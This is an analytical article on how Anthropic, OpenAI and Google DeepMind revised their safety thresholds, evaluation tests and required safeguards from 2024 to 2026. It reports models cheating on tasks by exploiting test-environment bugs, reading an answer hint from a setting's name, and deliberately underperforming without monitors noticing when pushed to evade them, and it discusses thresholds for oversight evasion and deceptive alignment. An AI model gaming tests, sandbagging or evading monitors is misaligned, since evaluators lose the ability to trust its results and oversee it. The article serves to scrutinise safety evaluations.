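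Anthropic explained the rewrite in general terms. The rewrite also ended the company's unconditional promise to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces to the first version of the policy. On thresholds, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet say in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed one, and that it preferred to ask developers for a strong argument that their models were safe.

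#### The April clarification

Readers soon pointed out that the February sentence was ambiguous. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean that AI capabilities as a whole improved twice as fast, or only that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). A model meets that version's acceleration test if the company comes to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities".

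The two readings are far apart, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough way to measure the gap. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying the researchers' labour by some factor speeds up algorithmic progress only by the square root of that factor. Labour would therefore have to increase by a factor of between 2² and 3², or four- to ninefold. A company whose researchers had become three times as productive would have met the threshold on the reading Anthropic rejected but not on the one it chose.

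Anthropic gave two accounts of how much it had changed. On its website, it described the April changes as minor updates that did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's own changelog, it also called them mostly clarificatory, but added that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". A comparison of the two texts supports the changelog:

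- Anthropic added the test of replacing its whole research staff. This widened the threshold, although any model that could do so would probably accelerate progress as well.
- The baseline changed from the pace of 2018 to 2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. This could make the threshold easier or harder to meet, depending on how fast the field would be moving anyway.
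- Anthropic no longer had to determine that a model could cause the doubling, only that automation was plausibly behind much of it and that a continuation of the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

In the same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4.6. It did not place Mythos Preview over the threshold.

#### The July narrowing and the November verdict

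In July, Anthropic kept the April baseline and added a second, the fastest sustained pace of progress it had seen without AI's help. Progress now has to be double both baselines. Anthropic also replaced "could lead to even greater acceleration" with "seems likely to lead".

Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much was 10 units a year. Because of a chip shortage, Anthropic would now expect a pace of only 7 without AI, but its actual pace is 15. This meets the rate test under the April wording, since 15 is more than twice 7. It fails under the July wording, which also requires the pace to be twice the earlier 10. Any pace that meets the July test also meets the April one, so the edit could only narrow the threshold. That fits Anthropic's decision not to count AI tools that only offset a slowdown.

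The new wording took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July and has a section on the updated threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR, which had seen the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

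The estimate was so close to 2 that the choice of baseline could have decided the verdict. To know whether it did, an outsider would need Anthropic's estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI, and the evidence behind that estimate. Cotra notes that the evidence METR found most informative is mostly redacted.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the narrower threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. The words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to conclude that it had met the threshold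 without waiting for a model that met the test. The July edit delayed that conclusion by about four months at most, if at all. Version 3.4 was still Anthropic's policy when Zinner wrote, two days after the filing.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Until March 2025, Anthropic's weapons threshold covered models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The March revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons. This widened the policy's scope, because a model might be useless to a novice and still save a team of government scientists years of work. A month earlier, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had warned that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, but that warning was about help for novices.

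In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic removed the mention of states. The new threshold referred to "threat actors", with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example, and required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic also limited both weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, so a model that helped only with a nuclear or radiological weapon would no longer have met either.

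Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026.

| | February to May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes |
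| How much of the work | Creating or obtaining the weapon and deploying it | The whole process from design to dissemination |
| Possible damage | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None given | Recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with only the best AI models of 2023 to help |

The edit raised the amount of help a model must provide to meet the threshold and lowered the amount of damage the weapon must be able to cause. A hypothetical model that saves an expert team a great deal of time on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but leaves the team needing a world-leading specialist for the hardest steps, would meet the old threshold but not the new one. A second model that fully replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would meet only the new threshold, because the old one required greater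 damage. Anthropic's explanation that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" is consistent with both changes.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the substitution of scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. A model could also make such a weapon more likely by speeding up people who already have the expertise. The new text is more specific, however. An outsider can at least ask whether a given team would still have to recruit one of a few hundred people, whereas "significantly help" does not specify how much help is significant.

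Claude Mythos 5 was the first major model that Anthropic assessed after the rewrite. According to gentic.news, Anthropic judged that the model met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and applied protections for both. In August, according to a news story carried by Webull, the company rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and did not say that its models could replace the scarce experts. Anthropic had also judged that its earlier models did not meet the novel-weapons threshold, so the rewrite didn't reverse a published finding that a model had met it. It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 would have met the old threshold. The model might well have given an expert team significant help, but the old wording also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

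### OpenAI's removals in April 2025

OpenAI made its largest changes in a single revision, the 2025 framework, which has no persuasion threshold. The 2023 framework had graded each model on persuasion, from low to critical. A model rated medium could write about as persuasively as an ordinary human author, and one rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

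In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for everything else. It had compared the model's articles and conversations on political topics with human-written ones. The model's were no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that the model had only marginally crossed into medium.

OpenAI also rated later models Medium for persuasion, including o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. It tested several of them on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. It estimated that the models' arguments were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90 percent of the human replies, and set the mark for clearly superhuman performance at 95 percent. The 2023 rules barred OpenAI from releasing a model that remained High after safeguards, but no model had been rated High for persuasion when OpenAI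 removed the category. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after it published the new framework, and did not have to rate either for persuasion.

OpenAI justified removing persuasion with new criteria for the risks it tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

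Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. The dispute is partly about the criteria themselves, because criteria that require sudden or irreversible harm will tend to exclude persuasion. If AI persuasion does serious damage, it will probably do so gradually, through many conversations with many people. But OpenAI did have a measurement problem, since nobody knows how to convert an impressive result, such as a model beating 90 percent of Reddit users in an argument, into an amount of severe harm.

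OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of "research categories", areas where it studies possible threats and develops tests without setting a threshold. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its own thresholds.

OpenAI split up model autonomy, the fourth of its original categories. AI self-improvement became a tracked category with High and Critical thresholds, while long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the research list. This removed the threshold for self-replication, much as Anthropic had removed its own six months earlier by turning it into a checkpoint.

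The self-improvement threshold also became harder to meet. Under the 2023 wording, a model could reach Critical by doing AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI's example was a model that found and confirmed a twofold gain in computing efficiency without help. The 2025 wording requires a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold speed-up. A model that found one twofold gain and no more would have fitted the 2023 example but would fail the sustained speed-up test. OpenAI's most recent models rated low or medium for autonomy, well short of Critical under either version.

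Finally, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels in every category, saying it had not used them in its practical work on safeguards. No safeguards changed, but outsiders lost a published sign that a model was getting closer to High, because they could no longer see a category move from low to medium.

### Google DeepMind's levels, 2024 to 2025

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, had seven Critical Capability Levels. One was for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. Two covered biological weapons, one for amateurs making known agents and the other for experts making new ones. The remaining four covered cyberattacks and machine-learning research.

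In February 2025, while releasing the Gemini 2.0 models, the company dropped the self-copying level and the level for biological experts. It replaced the amateur level with a broader one, which covers helping actors with few resources with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also added two levels for "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. The company presented these two levels as a response to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while working against them.

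In the third version of its framework, released in September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. Five months earlier, OpenAI had decided that it didn't need a threshold for persuasion, a related capability, and stopped tracking it. The two capabilities are not identical, because Google DeepMind's definition includes severe harm, while OpenAI's old levels were mostly about how convincing the model was.

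In the same version, the company widened its weapons level to cover actors with moderate resources as well as those with few. The change came soon after the company reported, in August, that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had come close enough to the old level to reach its early-warning score.

The research level moved the other way. In the February text, a model met it if it could substantially accelerate AI progress or had already done so, with twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example. By September, a model that could accelerate progress did not meet the level until the company had used it to do so. Anthropic chose the opposite rule in 2026, when it allowed expected acceleration to count. The September edit also replaced the only number in the definition with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has reached the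 level.

### The edits in order

| Date | Edit | Direction | Nearest model | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its self-replication threshold into a checkpoint | Removed as a trigger for ASL-3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Ability at that level did not need ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Wider | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Rapid AI progress could outpace its ability to assess risks |
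| February 2025 | Google DeepMind drops its self-copying level and adds two for instrumental reasoning | Removed in one area, wider in another | Gemini 2.0 | The additions address deceptive alignment |
| March 2025 | Anthropic divides its AI research threshold | Split | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for state weapons programmes | Wider | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
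| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and moves nuclear and radiological risks to research | Removed | o3 and o4-mini | New criteria for which risks to track |
| April 2025 | OpenAI divides model autonomy | Split, with self-replication removed | o3 and o4-mini | New criteria for which risks to track |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops the low and medium levels | Removed | o3 and o4-mini | The levels played no part in its practical work |
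| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and includes better-resourced actors in its weapons level | Wider | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Manipulation could cause severe harm in high-stakes settings |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the entry-level researcher threshold and adds one for sabotage | Removed in one area, wider in another | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prefers arguments for safety to fixed levels |
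| April 2026 | Anthropic defines "double the rate of progress" | Clarified, with some changes of substance | Claude Mythos Preview | Readers had found two meanings |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its novel-weapons threshold | Narrower on ability, wider on damage | Claude Mythos 5 | To track the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Anthropic adds a second baseline to its AI research threshold | Narrower | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor | A steady or slowing pace should not count |

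## Changes to the tests that decide whether a threshold is met

The evidence needed to meet a threshold can change while the threshold's wording stays the same. When OpenAI assessed its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it used definitions of High and Critical biological capability that it had written in April 2025. It had since replaced several of the tests, and some of the cutoffs were preliminary.

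Suppose a model solves 60 problems out of 100 and the cutoff is 50. If the developer replaces 20 of the solved problems with harder ones that the model can't solve, the score drops to 40, and the same model is now under the cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 65 would have the same effect. The developer might have a good reason for either change, such as the old problems having leaked onto the internet.

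The scoring rule can also determine whether a model meets a threshold, even if the tasks and the cutoff stay the same. METR had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated on software tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. According to R&D World, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard rule. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. By these estimates, the model would have exceeded a 100-hour limit only if cheating attempts counted as successes, and few people would think to write a rule about that into a policy.

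METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's findings, it judged from other test results and OpenAI's incident reports that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic has also had to replace scores with judgement, and has described the problem more openly than most.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which its testing had fallen short of its 2023 policy. In one case, the policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, and Anthropic used different ones without first changing the policy, which it considered ambiguous on this point. Anthropic believed, and may well have been right, that the new tasks were a better test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. But it did not report in the review how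 its model would have done on the old tasks, so readers couldn't tell whether the swap had affected the result.

Some tests also didn't prompt the model to reason step by step or allow it several attempts, and either omission can greatly lower a score. A model that solves a task on 20 percent of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked can keep trying until one does, so a test that allows only one attempt could place a model below the threshold even though it is dangerous in practice.

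The fourth lapse was that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to show a safety buffer. It had wanted its tests to give a warning while its models were still about a sixfold scale-up short of danger. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It dealt with three of them at least partly by changing the policy. It lengthened the interval between tests, removed the ambiguity about replacing tasks, and added a note about the buffer. The note was sensible, since a company can't keep a promise to measure something it doesn't know how to measure. Still, Anthropic concluded from a year of missed requirements that its policy needed more flexibility and better compliance tracking.

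### Staff surveys and the AI R&D-4 threshold

By late 2025, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer easily rule out AI R&D-4, its entry-level researcher threshold. The tests were research tasks, such as making code run faster and training small models, and a model had to score below set levels for Anthropic to easily rule the threshold out. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report it published with the model) that the model had roughly reached those levels. It therefore surveyed 18 employees who used its programming tool heavily. None thought the model could completely automate an entry-level research job, although their median estimate of their own productivity gain was 100 percent.

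Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic no longer considered them useful for ruling out the threshold. Anthropic still published the scores, but expected to drop the tests. It based its determination mainly on a second survey, in which none of 16 employees believed that better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic therefore complained in February 2026 about having to rely on subjective assessments.

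The survey was arguably closer to the written threshold than the tests had been, because the threshold is about replacing a junior colleague, and people who work with both the model and junior colleagues are well placed to compare them. Also, a tool that is very fast at some parts of the work and unreliable at others can double an experienced researcher's output without being able to do a junior researcher's whole job.

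But 16 people is a small sample. If one employee in ten thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 19 percent of the time. The respondents also worked for the company that would have had to act on a positive result. And a survey needs a cutoff as much as a test does. Nobody had to argue about whether zero out of 16 met the threshold, but if five people had said yes, Anthropic would have had to decide what that meant after seeing the result, unless it had chosen a cutoff beforehand.

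By publishing its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic did much of what it would have had to do if the model had met the threshold. A mistaken verdict by the 16 employees would therefore have done less damage.

After Anthropic dropped the threshold later in February, it relied on the overall pace of its research. This gave it a number again, but the number still depended on a judgement about how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Anthropic described its November conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 as uncertain too.

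### OpenAI's tests for High biological capability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the biology scores and their cutoffs, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning. High capability concerns help for novices, and OpenAI believes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main things holding novices back. It therefore uses four sets of questions about laboratory work and takes the cutoffs from human experts. In three of the tests, the cutoff is roughly the score that 80 percent of experts fall below. The fourth tests tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down, and its cutoff is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

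| Test for High | Cutoff | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the cutoff and, as a precaution, treated Astra as High. It allowed that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people could change this conclusion.

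Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions and, judging by the percentages, Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. If refusals count as wrong, Astra scored 63 percent and missed the cutoff. OpenAI counted them as correct, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90 percent. Leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Both of these scores are above the cutoff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and tests models for OpenAI, leaves refusals out of its own scores.

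Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but it makes progress between models hard to measure. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in its reported scores to the safety training behind those refusals, not to greater ability. In its framework, OpenAI had called for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. It did this for most of the Critical biology tests, and doing the same for the High tests would have removed the problem.

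OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because it thinks they may be saturated. Astra's unadjusted score on TroubleshootingBench was 48 percent, so models can still improve on it. The problem seems to be that new models clear the cutoff comfortably and no longer score in order of ability. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5.5, which OpenAI suggested might be due to saturation and noise.

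If OpenAI dropped both tests and added nothing, the tally would go from three out of four to one out of two with no change in the model. OpenAI doesn't decide by majority, so the verdict might stay the same, but ProtocolQA, the test that Astra failed, would make up half of the remaining evidence. TroubleshootingBench was still in use as of 30 October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists it among the tests for that model, which OpenAI assessed on work in the life sciences.

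Tests can also change while keeping their names. The virology test had 350 questions in July and 322 in September, but the cutoff stayed at 31 percent. That cutoff comes from a study of 36 virologists, and removing questions could make the test easier or harder than the one they took. The change makes little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 55.5 percent in July. Without the 28 missing questions, its score would have been about 60 percent if it had got them all wrong, or about 52 percent if it had got them all right. Both are far above the cutoff, but the missing questions could have decided the result for a model within a few points of 31 percent.

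### OpenAI's tests for Critical biological capability

A model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. Until July 2026, OpenAI had three automated tests for this threshold, all about biological design. For Astra, it kept one of them, retired the other two and added three new ones.

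| Test | Status | Cutoff | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, assemble properly | Kept | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations affect the human protein SHP2 | New | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which mammals' receptors let bat coronaviruses into cells | New | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how viruses that infect bacteria evolve (lower is better) | New | 9.40 | – | 12.58 |
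| Picking out the protein that binds to a target | Retired | 30% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that certain proteins bind to | Retired | 90% | 13.7% | 11.3% |

(Where OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse, the table gives the better score.) Astra reached none of the cutoffs, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

The protein-binding test had a serious fault that could have let a model reach an indicative threshold for Critical by guessing. Each problem gave the model five candidate proteins, only one of which bound to the target, and OpenAI did not tell it how many to look for. Some intermediate versions of the model got the number from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the phrase "single_true". In July, OpenAI reported the share of problems a model solved in at least one of four attempts. A model that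 used the clue in the setting's name and picked one protein at random on each attempt would solve 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, of the problems, which is nearly twice the cutoff.

Astra's score of zero is not very informative either. A model that consistently marked two or three candidates as binders could score zero even if it ranked them well, because its answer would never match the true set.

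Another AI system scored the DNA test by predicting how well each design would work. The cutoff was a 90 percent win rate against designs from a freely available program. OpenAI worried that a better score might mean only that a model had learned to copy the scoring system's mistakes. The three new tests use unpublished results from real experiments, so a model can't have memorised them and the scores don't depend on another model's predictions.

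These are good reasons for replacing the two tests. OpenAI also wrote that it had been working towards the replacements before it began testing Astra. If so, Astra's poor results on the old tests did not prompt the search for new ones. But OpenAI did not say clearly whether it had also fixed the new cutoffs by then, as its framework requires.

OpenAI called its approach to the new cutoffs preliminary and said that setting them was difficult. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, compared with 20 for the tests it retired. For the evolution test, it also used a baseline calculated from mutations in other experiments. It did not report how closely the 14 experts agreed. A cutoff of 0.60 has much stronger support if nearly all of them suggested something close to it than if their answers ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. OpenAI expects to change both the methods and the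 thresholds as it learns more.

The exact cutoffs hardly matter for Astra. OpenAI would have had to set the SHP2 cutoff a third lower, or the coronavirus cutoff 40 percent lower, for the model to reach it. Astra came closest on the AAV test, where it scored 88 percent of the cutoff, which had not changed since July.

Even the AAV test changed slightly. In July, OpenAI described giving the model a graphics processor, which speeds up many machine-learning calculations, and 1,000 sequences to predict. In September, it described an ordinary processor and 1,100 sequences. It gave Sol's score as 0.529 both times, so readers can't tell whether it tested Sol again under the new conditions. The difference probably didn't affect the verdict, but it makes the comparison between the two models less reliable.

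Astra did about as well as Sol or worse on two of SecureBio's broader biology tests. But it was the first model SecureBio had tested that could design workable proteins within the time and computing power allowed, and it slightly beat the previous record on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders. Protein design is close to what OpenAI's Critical tests are meant to measure, so the protein result is a reason for some caution about the flat scores on those tests.

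A low score is also weaker evidence if a model can fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. That doesn't show that Astra held back on the biology tests, where nobody had instructed it to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the same concern about a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, noting that its results on the High tests had slipped slightly.

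### OpenAI's tests for self-improvement

OpenAI defined its High threshold for self-improvement as a model having an effect on the company's researchers equivalent to giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024.

In April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI used four tests for this. One involved making changes to a large internal codebase (Monorepo-Bench), and another consisted of machine-learning competitions. A third contained 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The last was OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The highest score that OpenAI reported on those 20 problems was 5.8 percent, or about one problem. (The self-improvement verdict in that system card was about GPT-5.4 Thinking,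 an earlier model, perhaps because someone had copied the text and forgotten to update it.)

OpenAI changed the suite in July with GPT-5.6. It dropped Monorepo-Bench because models were close to saturating it, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A because some of its problems were unsolvable under test conditions. Unsolvable problems lower every model's score and make models look further from High than they are, so removing them made the evidence for a negative verdict less misleading. OpenAI also updated the competitions and added three tests, which cover writing efficient code for its own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, and improving an existing model in five hours. But it didn't publish Sol's scores on the two tests it dropped, so the 41 bugs became the main basis for comparing the old suite with the new one.

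On those bugs, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 percent. Five months later, Astra scored 78.05 percent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. OpenAI described this as still below its indicative threshold for High but gave no number for the threshold in its discussion of the result. The cutoff could therefore have been anywhere from 33 bugs, one more than Astra's score, to all 41. OpenAI's discussion of the four other tests gave no cutoffs either.

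It is hard to say whether Astra met the written definition. A human assistant who could fix 32 of 41 bugs that had each taken an experienced researcher hours or days would be very useful, and a company can run many copies of a model at once. But a mid-career engineer also decides what to try next and notices when a result looks wrong. OpenAI pointed out that its small training test does not show that a model can design and run training at the largest scale.

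None of the five tests directly measures the effect the definition describes. OpenAI could measure it more directly by comparing how long similar projects take with and without the model, or by giving access to randomly chosen teams first. It would still need a record of how its researchers worked in 2024.

There was also some evidence from real work. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI researcher had given GPT-5.6 Sol a fairly loose prompt and let it carry out post-training, the later stages of training, on a smaller model called Luna. Another researcher, Kathy Shi, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close". OpenAI had rated Sol below High. A success that a company picks for a presentation is weak evidence of the average effect on its staff, but this one involved the kind of work the definition is about.

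OpenAI had little to gain under its framework from keeping Astra below High in self-improvement. The only requirement listed for that rating is security that meets OpenAI's High standard, and Astra's ratings in biology and cybersecurity already required at least that. About eleven weeks later, in November, OpenAI determined that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the High threshold in self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that met it, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, gave it credit for admitting this.

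### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's tests have alert thresholds, which are scores set low enough that a model should reach one before it reaches the corresponding Critical Capability Level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares mitigations. It decides separately whether the model has reached the Critical Capability Level.

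Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the capability level itself, but decided to test hacking ability more often and speed up its work on mitigations. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning score for weapons that August, the company added safeguards as a precaution and continued its assessment. In November, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the company again judged that the model was below the capability level.

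This arrangement makes a high score easier to accept, because the immediate consequence is more work rather than a halt. But once every new model reaches an alert threshold, reaching it provides little information, and the verdict depends entirely on the follow-up assessment.

Google DeepMind has looked at its own records for evidence of automated research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

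Evidence of this kind fits the company's written definition of the level better than a benchmark would, because since September 2025 a model has met that level only if the company has used it to accelerate progress. But Google DeepMind both built the index and decided what had caused the one result above the trend. In late November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The effect may have grown in the weeks between the two statements, or he may have been counting something that the index doesn't, and the published figures don't show which.

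### Running old and new tests side by side

Developers need to be able to replace their tests. A saturated test provides little evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a faulty one can mislead in either direction. OpenAI's protein-binding test could have raised a false alarm, while its unsolvable research problems made models look less capable than they were. A developer still using only its 2025 tests would by now learn very little from them about its newest models.

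Replacing a test invites suspicion because the developer also chooses when to do it, usually after seeing how its recent models have done. The best safeguard is to run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both sets of scores. When statistical offices change the basket of goods behind an inflation index, they similarly calculate the old and new versions for an overlapping period.

OpenAI reported Astra's results on both the old and new tests for Critical biology capability. Astra was below the cutoff on all three old tests and all four new ones, so replacing the tests did not change the verdict. OpenAI also published Sol's scores on some of the new tests, which lets readers compare the two models on both sets. If OpenAI had done the same for self-improvement in July, outsiders could have checked whether dropping Monorepo-Bench had removed a result suggesting High capability.

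Comparing scores from separate system cards is less reliable. In July, OpenAI reported SecureBio's results on ReproBAIT, in which a model tries to rebuild biological AI systems from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards reached 85 percent of the published performance. The September report gave 83 percent for the equivalent version of Astra, and 69 percent for Sol on the six tasks Astra had attempted. Astra therefore did better than Sol on the same tasks, although comparing the 85 and 83 percent scores would suggest a slight decline.

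Even a proper overlap between old and new tests may not show that their cutoffs are equally demanding. The two sets agree about Astra, but Astra was well below most of the cutoffs in both. A later model might reach one of the old cutoffs while staying below all the new ones, and nobody would know if OpenAI had stopped running the old tests. A stricter rule would keep an old test going for several more models and treat the threshold as possibly met if a model reached either cutoff. That rule would be a mistake for a test that a model can pass by guessing, but reasonable for one that is merely less informative than its replacement.

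Outside testers can also provide some continuity, because they decide when to change their own benchmarks. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the nonprofit SecureBio, reports mixed changes relative to earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release, a little under three weeks after first getting access.

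A new test also needs a trial period before any decision depends on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that OpenAI used for its determinations from those it ran for information. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, which is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, the model invents methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately.

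OpenAI can later use tests it listed as informational to decide whether a model has met a threshold, as it did for Astra in September with hacking tests it had listed in July. A trial period helps it find leaks and unsolvable questions before it relies on the tests. But the company also sees how its models score before it has to choose a cutoff. It could avoid this by asking outside experts to set the cutoff without seeing the scores, and by publishing the cutoff with a date before it tests the next model.

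## Changes to what must happen once a threshold is met

A developer needs almost no resources to write a threshold and fairly few to test for it. Most go to the required response. In May 2025, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. If a model needed the standard and Anthropic could not meet it or provide an adequate substitute, the company would have to delete the weights. It would also have to stop training any model at least as capable until it met the standard.

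A developer that wants to avoid the expense of the required safeguards can narrow the threshold or conclude that its model hasn't reached it, but both become harder to defend as models improve. It can also weaken the safeguards themselves. This works even when everyone agrees that the model has crossed the threshold, and it attracts less attention because few outsiders read footnotes about which employees a security plan covers.

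There are also better reasons to revise what a developer must do once a threshold is met. Developers often commit to safeguards before they know how burdensome those safeguards will be, and one that proves very burdensome but protects very little is a bad one. Anthropic, for example, had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, so it could learn what it had committed to only as its models approached those levels.

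### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

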